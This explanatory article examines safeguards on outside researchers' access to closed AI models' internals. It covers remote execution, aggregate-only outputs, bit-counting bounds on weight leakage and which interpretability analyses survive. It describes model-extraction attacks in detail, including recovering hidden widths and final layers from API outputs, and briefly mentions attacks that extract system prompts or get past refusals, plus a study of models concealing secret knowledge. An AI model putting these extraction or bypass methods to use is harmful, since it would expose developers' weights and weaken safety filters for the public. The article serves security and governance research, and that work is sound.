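# Technical safeguards on outside researchers' access to the internals of closed AI models

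## What does a query to a model's internals return, and what is there to protect?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the layout of the computation) can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Outsiders can send text to these models and get text back.

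Researchers who test a closed model for safety sometimes need more than its text output, because they want to know what the model computes on the way to an answer and whether changing that computation changes the answer. But a detailed reply can also help someone copy the model or work out its design. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats access and security as separate needs of AI governance and notes that the two can conflict. Technical safeguards are meant to provide some of both. Developers can run the researcher's code on their own machines, return only statistics, add noise, cap the number of queries, keep logs, review code or use sealed hardware.

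### One prompt through a model

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for teaching beginners, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works on. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone, so the whole prompt comes to about ten. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector by itself. Both steps add to what was already there:

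activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Its number of entries is the hidden width, d. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 10 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 1.3 million, before the model outputs a single token.

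After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each possible next token a score called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of all the results. "Rome" gets the highest probability. For a longer answer, the model appends the new token to its input and runs again.

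A gradient measures how much one number, say the logit for "Rome", would change if each activation, input or weight changed slightly. The researcher picks the number, and a procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the output. If g is the gradient at some activation, a small change δ in that activation changes the logit by roughly g · δ. The gradient for one activation has d entries, while the gradient for the weights has one entry per weight and is therefore as large as the model itself.

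Researchers use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that these searches are stronger and more efficient than unguided ones, and that many attacks without access to gradients estimate them instead, which takes many queries. Gradients are harder to use on text because tokens can't be changed by small amounts. One workaround is to attack the model's activations directly.

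### Interventions, probes and sparse dictionaries

Researchers cannot tell whether a model uses an activation just by looking at it, so they change it and see whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues run a second prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris". They copy the activation at layer 20 for the token "Tower" and put it in the same layer of the Colosseum run. The model then completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris" instead of "Rome", so that one activation was enough to change the answer, at least for this pair of prompts. If the answer had stayed "Rome", the relevant information would have been somewhere else. A single swap proves little, so researchers repeat it across layers, tokens and prompt pairs. With ten tokens and 32 layers, a complete sweep of one pair takes 320 runs.

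Other interventions set part of the model to zero, or add a vector to an activation to strengthen some concept. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that the added vector reaches every later layer, because each layer only adds to what it receives. An intervention need not return any internal numbers, and the researcher may see only that the answer changed.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that tries to predict some property from a model's activations. It can find information that the output does not show. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports, for instance, that models can encode the direction of a causal relation while their yes/no answers fail to express it. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor with text access can only collect conversations and look for pandering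 to conservatives or liberals. If a probe could not tell from the activations which of the two the user had claimed to be, that would be stronger evidence that the answers do not depend on the user's claimed politics. A weak probe could fail even if the information were there, so the auditor would have to try good ones. A successful probe would be weaker evidence that the answers do depend on the user's claimed politics, because the model may hold the information without using it.

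Probes require the researcher to know what to look for. A sparse dictionary does not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the method as finding a fixed list of vectors such that each activation is close to a weighted sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …, with nearly every c equal to zero

Researchers hope that each vector v stands for something a person can recognise. The popular way to find the list of vectors, called a dictionary, is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and rebuild activations. Training a probe or learning a dictionary requires many activations, and a developer may be unwilling to share them.

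### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues sort access by what an outsider can do. A useful middle case is "de facto white-box" access, in which the outsider can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

| Access | What the outsider can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and observe outputs | Test sets, manual search for harmful outputs |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Attacks guided by probabilities |
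| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the hosted model without holding the weights | Gradient-based attacks, interpretability, fine-tuning (further training) |
| White-box | Do all of this with full access to the weights | Copying the model |

They add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

The literature does not use the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" consistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Their "white-box" access covers activations, gradients and custom fine-tuning, and does not require the weights to leave the developer's servers. A developer that announces white-box access may therefore mean that it will hand over the weights or only that it will allow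 these operations on its own servers, so it is safer to ask what leaves the server.

Keeping the weights on the server does not guarantee their security. Casper and colleagues call a ban on sharing weights neither necessary nor sufficient for security. A small subset of the weights would probably be of little use to an attacker, whereas certain products of weights and activations might allow the attacker to reconstruct the weights. "De facto white-box" describes an aim, and whether an interface achieves it depends on what it returns.

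The broader idea is structured access, which means letting people use a model without giving them the information that makes it up. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes a model as both a tool that people can use and information, a file that people can copy. Structured access requires controls on modification and reproduction as well as use, since a user who can rebuild the model can remove the other controls. Separating use from information works fairly well for ordinary customers, but it is much harder for interpretability researchers, because they study the information itself. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane asks how much of a model's internal functioning developers can expose without letting an attacker steal it, and suggests that researchers submit code and receive only results.

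According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. In one exception, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months under scoped access rules.

### What researchers have asked for

The most direct evidence on what access researchers need comes from *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), which coded 66 safety papers by the access they used and drew on interviews with 12 researchers. Needs differed sharply by field. Evaluation researchers, who measure what models do, mostly managed with sampling, plus some fine-tuning and information about the model. Alignment researchers relied on fine-tuning, and robustness researchers needed fine-tuning and gradients, though only seven papers support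 the robustness finding. Interpretability researchers needed the most access because they had to inspect and change both weights and activations. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used open models and two used models from mixed sources. None relied solely on a developer's public interface.

Researchers can use open-weight models instead of closed ones for many interpretability questions, though not all, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Seven of the twelve interviewees mentioned abilities that appeared only in the largest models. One saw little point in looking for the mechanism of a skill that the available open model barely had. This objection is somewhat weaker now because open models have improved a great deal since 2023. But a safety finding about one model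 still may not hold for another.

One interviewee thought that researchers could map where information sits in a model without seeing the actual numbers. Another replied, in effect, that any such service would still reveal the number and size of the model's components. Bucknall and Trager note that someone can train a probe without viewing the activations it learns from, and can switch off part of a model without knowing that part's original values. Even so, they left activations and gradients out of the core features they recommended for a research interface, which were logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and better documentation.

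### What can leak

The weights are the obvious asset to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and cites national security as another reason to guard the weights.

Details of a model's design take less data to convey than its weights, so they leak more easily. Knowing the hidden width, layer types or training method can save a competitor money. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture but withheld GPT-4's. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator might infer the hidden width from output token probabilities alone.

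A model's capabilities can be copied without its weights or design. Bucknall and Trager point to imitation, in which someone fine-tunes a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Imitation requires only text outputs, so no safeguard on internals will stop it. Evaluators may also need a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and a malicious evaluator could misuse it.

Training data may include personal information, copyrighted text or material that the developer paid to collect. Some attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Evaluators run these attacks to measure how much the model leaks, but a dishonest evaluator could use the same code to exploit the leak. Knowledge of safety measures is also sensitive, because anyone who learns a filter's weak points can get dangerous help from the model, and the public bears the harm.

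Researchers also need to keep some things secret from the developer, including their test questions and metrics. A developer that sees the questions can train the model on them, and one that knows the metric can raise the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering-wheel position. An AI developer would not need such software, because it hosts the model and usually knows when a test is under way. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy" for the problem of protecting both sides. However, after one outside audit, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors more if it had known more about their approach, which is an argument for less secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could get much of that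 benefit by giving evaluators more access and information, which would preserve the evaluators' independence.

### Who might leak it

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rate threats to remote evaluation on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much the threat depends on intent. Three kinds of leaker stand out in their scenarios. A careless researcher leaves login details in an unsecured repository, which involves almost no intent. A dishonest researcher, such as a rogue contractor, has few resources but high intent. An intruder gets into a researcher's account by phishing (tricking its owner into revealing the password). The intruder could be a state intelligence service, which would be at the top of both scales.

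Safeguards do not work equally well against dishonest researchers, careless researchers and intruders. A confidentiality agreement may deter a dishonest researcher and perhaps make a careless one more careful, but it does not deter an intruder who sends requests under the name of someone the developer has already vetted. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, and Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely to leak know-how, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another, but neither judgement is based on a count of incidents.

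### Input privacy and output privacy

Tlaie and Farrell organise their safeguards using the structured transparency framework from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). Structured transparency means that the right people learn the right things and nothing else. Two of its components are input privacy, which concerns who can see the data while a computer works on it, and output privacy, which concerns what the recipient can infer from the result. An envelope gives a letter input privacy because the postal service can carry it without reading it. The letter's output privacy depends on what the writer left out.

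Suppose a researcher sends the Colosseum experiment to a developer's server. Input privacy would mean that the researcher never sees the weights and, ideally, that the developer never sees the prompts. Remote execution hides the weights, and trusted execution environments, which keep data encrypted from the machine's own operator, aim to hide both. Output privacy depends on what the server returns, which could be a full activation of 4,096 numbers, an average over a thousand prompts, or the word "Paris". Aggregate-only output, noise and query budgets all limit what the output reveals. Neither kind of privacy guarantees the other. For example, a perfectly sealed machine that returned every activation on request would have excellent input privacy but hardly any output privacy.

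The framework also covers verification, such as proof that the server ran the right model, and governance, meaning who may change the rules. Logs and code review belong mainly to these two areas. They can reduce the researcher's privacy; a code reviewer, for example, learns the researcher's method.

Output privacy is the harder of the two to restore after a mistake. Trask and colleagues describe a "copy problem", in which nothing technical limits what people can do with information once they receive it. A developer can close an account or withdraw a model, but a researcher who has already received an activation can still keep it, share it and combine it with others.

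## How many bits about the weights can one answer reveal?

A researcher who keeps an activation also keeps whatever it reveals about the weights. On average, an answer such as an activation cannot reveal more bits about the weights than it contains.

### The counting bound

Suppose a model had a single 8-bit weight, which could take 256 values, all equally likely as far as an attacker knows. The attacker asks whether the weight is in the upper half of the range. Either answer halves the candidates to 128, which reveals one bit. Asking the same question again reveals nothing more. If the attacker instead asks whether the weight is exactly 200, the answer will usually be "no", which rules out only one of the 256 candidates. Averaged over both answers, that question reveals about 0.04 bits.

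The technical name for this average is mutual information. Let W be the weights and A the answer to a query. The entropy H(W) is the attacker's uncertainty about the weights in bits, which is log₂ of the number of candidates if all are equally likely. H(W | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attacker has seen the answer. Mutual information is the difference between them:

I(W; A) = H(W) − H(W | A)

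It comes out the same the other way round, as the attacker's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the attacker knew the weights:

I(W; A) = H(A) − H(A | W) ≤ H(A) ≤ length of A in bits

An answer of L bits can reveal at most L bits of information about the weights, because it has at most 2^L possible values. This bound treats the query as known, so only the answer can provide new information about the weights. The "answer" must include everything the attacker observes, even the response time.

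By the chain rule, the total information in a series of answers is the sum of what each answer reveals beyond the earlier ones. This total cannot exceed the combined length of the answers, even if the attacker bases each query on previous replies or pools replies sent to several accounts.

The bound applies to the average, so a single answer can exceed it. If an attacker asks whether an 8-bit weight is 200 and it is, the one-bit answer "yes" reveals all 8 bits. But such a guess has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

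### A trillion weights

A model with 10¹² weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or 1 terabyte (TB). An activation vector with 10,000 entries at 16 bits each takes up 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes (KB). Fifty million of these vectors therefore take up as much space as the weights.

| Answer | Size | Answers that equal the model in size |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 8 × 10¹² |
| One 16-bit number, such as a probe's accuracy | 2 bytes | 5 × 10¹¹ |
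| One activation, or the gradient for it | 20 KB | 5 × 10⁷ |
| All activations for ten tokens in a 100-layer model | 20 MB | 5 × 10⁴ |
| The gradient for all the weights, at 16 bits per entry | 2 TB | less than one |

In a 100-layer model, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 100,000 activations, so 500 such texts are enough to produce fifty million. By contrast, a researcher who received a thousand 16-bit numbers a day would need more than a million years to collect a terabyte. Counting bits is most useful when the answers are this limited, because a few kilobytes of answers cannot contain a terabyte of weights, however clever the attacker is.

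The last column is not a safe minimum, because an attacker may be content with an approximate copy. If 4 bits per weight were good enough, all its numbers would halve.

### Redundant answers and tiny secrets

Counting the bytes in an answer can greatly overstate how much it reveals about the weights. In the final layer, for example, the logit for "Rome" is w · h, where h is the activation that enters the final matrix and w is that matrix's row for "Rome". The gradient of the logit with respect to h is therefore w. A researcher who asks for this gradient receives 10,000 of the model's weights in a 20 KB answer. At 8 bits each, those weights amount to 10 KB, half the answer's length. If the researcher asks for the same gradient on another prompt, the answer is w again and reveals nothing new, but it still adds 20 KB to the count.

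Logits are also redundant, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes all 100,000 logits from the d numbers in h. The possible outputs therefore lie in a d-dimensional space. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to measure models' hidden widths from their outputs. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, new outputs stopped adding independent directions after about 2,048. The method found the width of five out of six open models to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but uses only 757 directions at its usual precision.

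The same outputs also reveal most of the final matrix. With d = 10,000, that matrix has 10⁹ weights, or 1 gigabyte (GB) at 8 bits each, and 10,000 independent outputs come to 2 GB at 16 bits per logit. Up to this point, the number of output bits is a fair guide to how much they reveal about the matrix. Later outputs are just as long but add little about the final layer, because they fall in a space that the attacker already knows. Their positions in that space depend on the earlier layers, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the final layer, because the rest of the model is not linear.

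Counting bits can also make an answer look safer than it is, because some valuable secrets take only a few bits. Fourteen bits are enough to identify any hidden width up to 16,384. An attacker who knows which widths are common needs fewer. The original LLaMA models came in four widths, so two bits would tell them apart. One bit can identify which of the two usual types of normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers, a model uses, and Carlini and colleagues could tell this from the outputs. Anyone who receives a complete activation can find the hidden width by counting its entries. A budget large enough for any useful research will exceed 14 bits, so a developer that wants to hide the width has to control the kind of answer that leaves the server as well as the amount of information.

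### What Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tried their method, with OpenAI's permission, on five models that the company was selling in January 2024.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
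| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team extracted the final matrix only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. They recovered each matrix multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix, and after correcting for that factor, the typical error per weight was below 0.001. The team saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The result mattered because no one had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed commercial language model.

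OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five most likely tokens, not complete logit vectors, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Each feature had legitimate uses, but together they exposed every logit. After the team disclosed the problem, OpenAI stopped score adjustments from affecting the reported log-probabilities, and Google also changed its interface, so the attack would not work in the same way today. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, for a handful of models and only through workarounds.

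Carlini and colleagues also compared their methods with the counting bound. If the interface returns only the name of the most likely token and lets the customer adjust 300 scores at a time, each answer reveals about 8 bits, and learning one logit to 18 bits of precision takes at least three queries on average. Their best method needed 3.7, so an attacker who chooses queries well can come close to the bound. However, the calculation assumes that all logit values in a range are equally likely, which the team admits is unrealistic.

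### Activations and gradients

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many bits one activation or gradient reveals about a language model's weights. Reuel and colleagues' open questions include the broader one of how forms of access between black-box and white-box affect the risk of model theft.

Researchers have measured leakage in bits for secrets other than weights. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, define the leakage of a query as the mutual information between what the attacker sees and what the attacker wants to know. They studied attacks that extract a hidden system prompt, get past a model's refusals or recover text that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was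 visible. For attacks that adapted to each reply, the number of queries was inversely proportional to the leakage. The mathematics would also work for weights, but the experiments do not cover them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) comes a little closer to weights by measuring how much a fairness audit reveals about which model is being audited. If the answers cut the list of candidates fifty-fold, to 20, the auditor has learned about 5.64 bits. This calculation requires a list of candidates, though, and nobody can list the possible weights of a large model.

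Researchers who study activations and weights count queries instead. The simplest case is a linear layer whose input and output are both visible. The output is the input multiplied by the weights, so each observation gives equations for the weights. These equations have only one solution once there are as many independent observations as the layer has inputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 outputs, the weights fill 400 MB, and the 10,000 output vectors that determine them fill 800 MB, with little redundancy.

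Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that this works in practice on small models. They attacked a type of encrypted service that saves time by letting the customer's computer see activations in scrambled order. They undid the scrambling well enough to solve for the weights, using 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. At commercial prices, either attack would cost less than a dollar. The copies were clearly worse at first. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.1 to 47.9, but at most six minutes of further training brought it down to 21.2. Accuracy fell as the models got larger, and nobody has shown that the attack works on a model thousands of times the size.

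Not every activation is so informative. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) studies an attacker who chooses the vector that enters one MLP step and sees the vector that comes out, much as a researcher might intervene on an activation and then read the result. A nonlinear function sits between the two vectors. In small image models with a width of 64, the attack needed 8,193 queries (2d² + 1, where d is the width) to recover the directions of the first layer's weights with an average cosine similarity of more than 0.91 (1 would be perfect). If the method worked unchanged at d = 10,000, it would need 200 million answers, or 4 TB, for a step whose weights fill less than 1 GB. Counting the bits in the answers would then overstate what this attacker learns by a factor of about 5,000. A better attack might need fewer answers.

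There is less evidence on gradients. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result that gradients are enough to copy a two-layer network almost bit for bit if it uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) uses gradients and hidden activations in several stages of its attack, which it calls "assisted extraction" because ordinary customers would not have that data.

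### What would improve on counting

A better estimate would need a realistic prior, meaning a probability for each possible set of weights before the attacker asks anything. Mutual information is undefined without a prior, and nobody has a realistic one for the weights of a large model. The terabyte in the example assumes that every setting of every weight is equally likely, but training does not produce weights at random, and an attacker may already know a lot about them. If a closed model were a fine-tuned version of a public one, most of its terabyte would already be public, and the rest might fit into far fewer answers than the table indicates.

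The estimate would also have to allow for symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the model's behaviour the same. For instance, the 40,000 units inside an MLP step can swap places, as long as their connections move with them. No text output can reveal their original order, and a thief does not need it. This symmetry hardly affects the count, since the order takes about 70 KB to write down and the units' weights take 800 MB. Rotations matter more. Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone cannot determine the final matrix exactly, because rotating the activations and adjusting the weights to match gives the same outputs. With d = 10,000, that leaves about 50 million numbers undetermined, or 5% of the final matrix. A researcher who sees the activations also learns which rotation is the real one, because a rotated model has different activations.

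*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified attention step. With a single attention head (one unit that selects which earlier tokens to draw on), d² + d scalar answers are enough to recover all d² + d parameters, or one parameter per answer. With several heads, different parameters can produce exactly the same function, so no number of queries can tell them apart.

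The third ingredient is the attacker's computing power. Mutual information measures what an attacker with unlimited computing power could infer, and real attackers can infer less. For example, Finlayson and colleagues studied how the normalisation before the final layer also makes logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who knew this ellipse would learn more about the final layer than the d-dimensional space reveals. About d²/2 outputs determine the ellipse. For a model with a width of 8,192, that is 34 million outputs, which would cost about $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. But the known methods of fitting the ellipse take time proportional to d⁶. Extrapolating from ellipses of at most 256 dimensions, Finlayson and colleagues give a rough estimate of thousands of years on 64 processors.

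Computing power also limits attacks that rely on answers containing much less information. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovers nearly all of a network's neurons from its predicted labels alone, but the networks in its experiments are only 16 neurons wide.

Limits that depend on how much computation an attack needs can disappear. Finlayson and colleagues could not rule out a faster way of using the outputs, and an attacker who has stored them could use it if one is found. The counting bound is cruder, but it does not depend on what attackers will be able to compute later.

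## Which analyses survive when only summary statistics leave the server?

Many analyses of a model's internals produce very small results. A researcher might use 100,000 activations, about 2 GB at 20 KB each, to learn that a probe is right 87% of the time, a figure that fits in two bytes. With remote execution, the analysis can run next to the model, so the activations never have to leave the server. An aggregate-only rule would require them to stay there.

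### From a script to a result

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system for remote execution. NNsight is a Python library for experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs these experiments on large models. NDIF's main purpose is to spare researchers the cost of hosting, since a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about 1 TB of GPU memory.

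One of their examples resembles the Colosseum experiment. The researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B a prompt about the Colosseum and another about the Louvre, then copies the Colosseum activation at one layer into the Louvre run. The model's answer for the Louvre changes from "Paris" to "Rome". On NDIF, such an experiment goes through five steps:

1. The researcher's computer loads an empty version of the model, which has the names and sizes of all the parts but no weights.
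2. The researcher writes ordinary code. One line copies the activation, and another marks the model's output with the command .save().
3. NNsight converts the code into an intervention graph, which lists the researcher's operations and the places where they connect to the model. A "getter" takes a value out of the model's computation, here the Colosseum activation, and a "setter" puts a value in.
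4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, and the machines that hold the model run the researcher's operations in between the model's own.
5. The server deletes each value once no remaining operation needs it, unless the researcher marked it with .save(). The researcher's computer then downloads the saved values.

The Colosseum activation moves from one run to the other without leaving the server, which saves time and bandwidth. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over many people's computers and sends activations to the researcher to change and return. NDIF was much faster at this kind of experiment because it calculated the score on the server and sent back only that score.

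According to NNsight's guide for AI agents, newer versions of the library compile the researcher's Python code and run it directly, and any text the code prints during a remote run comes back as a log message. So a developer who wanted to control what leaves the server would have to restrict the log as well as .save().

NDIF has no reason to restrict either, because it hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download. On *The Fabric*, a page about the service, NDIF promises that users can examine and modify every step of the computation. The remote example on NNsight's package page from November 2026 saves a whole layer's activations. NDIF's protections mostly stop users from interfering with each other, for instance by preventing one person's experiment from permanently changing the shared model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to closed models a key limitation,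 but they think companies could run a similar system and keep their weights secret.

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024), one of the system's developers, proposes a cap on outgoing bandwidth, arguing that researchers can do all their legitimate work on the server and download very little. A provider could set the cap so low that copying a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years. With a cap of 5 GB a day across all users, a full copy of the terabyte model from the last section would take 200 days. But the same cap would allow 250,000 complete activations a day, and a single one reveals the hidden width. A developer that wants to protect more than the complete set of weights also has to restrict the kinds of results the server returns.

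### An aggregate-only rule

Suppose a developer hosts a closed model on a similar system but limits what the server returns. Researchers choose from a list of permitted functions, each of which returns a single number, such as the accuracy of a probe or the average change in a logit. That number must summarise at least 1,000 texts. The server rounds it to three decimal places and sends back nothing else, not even printed text or detailed error messages.

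It may seem unnecessarily strict to return single numbers when an average activation, with its 10,000 entries, is also a summary statistic. But averages keep linear relationships intact. If a layer multiplies each input x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output y, then

average of y = W × average of x

An attacker could therefore solve for the weights from averages just as from single inputs and outputs, though with some error from rounding. Averaging does not hide the row of weights in the gradient of the logit for "Rome", because that row is the same for every prompt.

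Statistical offices publish averages because each secret, such as one person's income, belongs to a single record, and the other records dilute it. A model's weights are used to process every text, so adding texts does not dilute them. The minimum of 1,000 texts therefore mainly protects individual activations. Reducing 10,000 numbers to one does more to protect the weights.

### What each analysis needs back

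| Analysis | What the researcher needs back | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | One number per probe | Survives |
| Average effect of an intervention | One number per layer and token position | Survives |
| Similarity between layers | One number per pair of layers | Survives |
| Attribution scores | One number per component, often for a single prompt | Reduced to averages over prompts |
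| Texts that most excite a feature | The texts | Reduced to counts by category |
| Circuit tracing | The links between features on a single prompt | Fails |
| Debugging | Intermediate values, sizes, error messages | Fails |

Probes work well when only summary statistics leave the server, because researchers already report their results as single numbers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as probes for three kinds of audit. One audit tested whether a probe could tell lies from honest replies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Its score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply. For this audit, "only the first hidden layer of access" was crucial. Internal access was decisive in the second audit, which tried to detect a developer that answers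 a query with the model's response to some other input. In the third, which estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and larger probes mattered more than access.

All these scores could leave a server that releases only summary statistics, if the developer finds a way to train the probes there. But the researcher would not see which examples a probe got wrong, and a lie detector that had only learned to recognise long replies could still score well. Separate scores for long and short replies would expose this mistake, but the researcher would have to suspect it already to ask for them.

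Interventions also work well under this restriction. The complete sweep of ten tokens and 32 layers, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, comes to 320 numbers, or 640 bytes. But an intervention that raises a logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, so the list of permitted functions should include the standard deviation. Causal scrubbing, which Tlaie and Farrell list among the methods open to outside evaluators, would also survive. The researcher starts with an explanation of how the model does something, works out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, swaps them, and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same on average.

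To compare two layers, researchers often use centred kernel alignment. Let X and Y hold the activations of the same texts at the two layers, one row per text, after subtracting each column's average. Then

similarity = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is close to 1 if texts that look alike at one layer also look alike at the other. A 100-layer model has 4,950 pairs of layers, which take up about 10 KB. Unfortunately, the number of pairs also reveals the number of layers. The developer could merge the layers into ten blocks and return 45 numbers, at some cost in detail.

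Attribution scores estimate how much each part of the model contributed to an answer. Attribution patching is a cheap approximation to the sweep of interventions. For each activation, it multiplies the gradient g by the change that an intervention would make:

score = g · (new activation − old activation)

The researcher needs one run for each of the two prompts and one pass of backpropagation, compared with 320 runs for the sweep. The sample code from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sends the activations and gradients back to the researcher's computer, but the server could also multiply them and return only the scores. The rule would allow averages per layer, and the researcher could check the highest ones with real interventions. It would not allow scores for the separate words of one prompt, so a researcher could not find out why the model gave a particular alarming answer.

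### When the researcher has to look

Researchers usually find out what a feature in a sparse dictionary stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active. If the texts come from a public collection of a million, the server could identify twenty of them in about 50 bytes, but this would break the rule that only summary statistics may leave the server, because the answer concerns individual texts. Within the rule, the server could report what share of the 1,000 most active texts are in French or contain computer code. This works if somebody thought of the right category beforehand. A developer might reasonably make an exception for public texts, since the researcher would learn only their order, not the sizes of the activations.

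Looking at individual inputs can help researchers find things they didn't know to test for. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models that keep a secret from the user. Asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", one model refuses to answer, but its internal activity during the refusal points strongly to "female". The researchers apply a sparse dictionary to the activations for individual prompts to see which features are active. Under the aggregate-only rule, someone who suspected that the model was hiding the user's gender could test a probe for it, but someone with no idea what the secret was would have to guess which probe to ask for.

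Circuit tracing is also difficult when only summary statistics leave the server. A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour. To find one, researchers can use transcoders, which break up the model's computation into recognisable features, and then follow which features affect which others on a given prompt. The result is a diagram with many links, which the researcher has to read. Averaging over 1,000 prompts does not help much, because different prompts activate different features. A researcher who already has a candidate circuit can test it with path patching, which changes an activation along only one route through the model. The average effect of that change can leave the server. But a circuit found in an open model will rarely be in the same place in a closed one, so the researcher would have to search for its counterpart using only averages.

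Debugging is a less obvious loss, and it affects every other analysis. NNsight lets researchers check a script before the real run by using placeholder data to work out the size of every value. In the NNsight guide's example, this check returns 768, the hidden width of the smallest GPT-2 model. The guide also shows the error that appears when a script tries to access layer 100 of a model with fewer layers. Seven such attempts, each succeeding or failing, would be enough to find the number of layers in any model with up to 128. A developer that wants to hide its model's design can't offer the size check or detailed error messages, and would have to send back a plain "failed".

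Researchers could write and test their scripts on an open model first, but some mistakes would still appear only on the closed one. If the closed model's tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into three tokens instead of four, the script may copy an activation from the wrong position. The average effect would then be near zero, as it would if the layer did not matter. To help catch such mistakes, researchers could include an intervention whose result they already know. For example, replacing every activation at one layer with those from the other prompt should always change the answer.

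### Two averages that differ by one text

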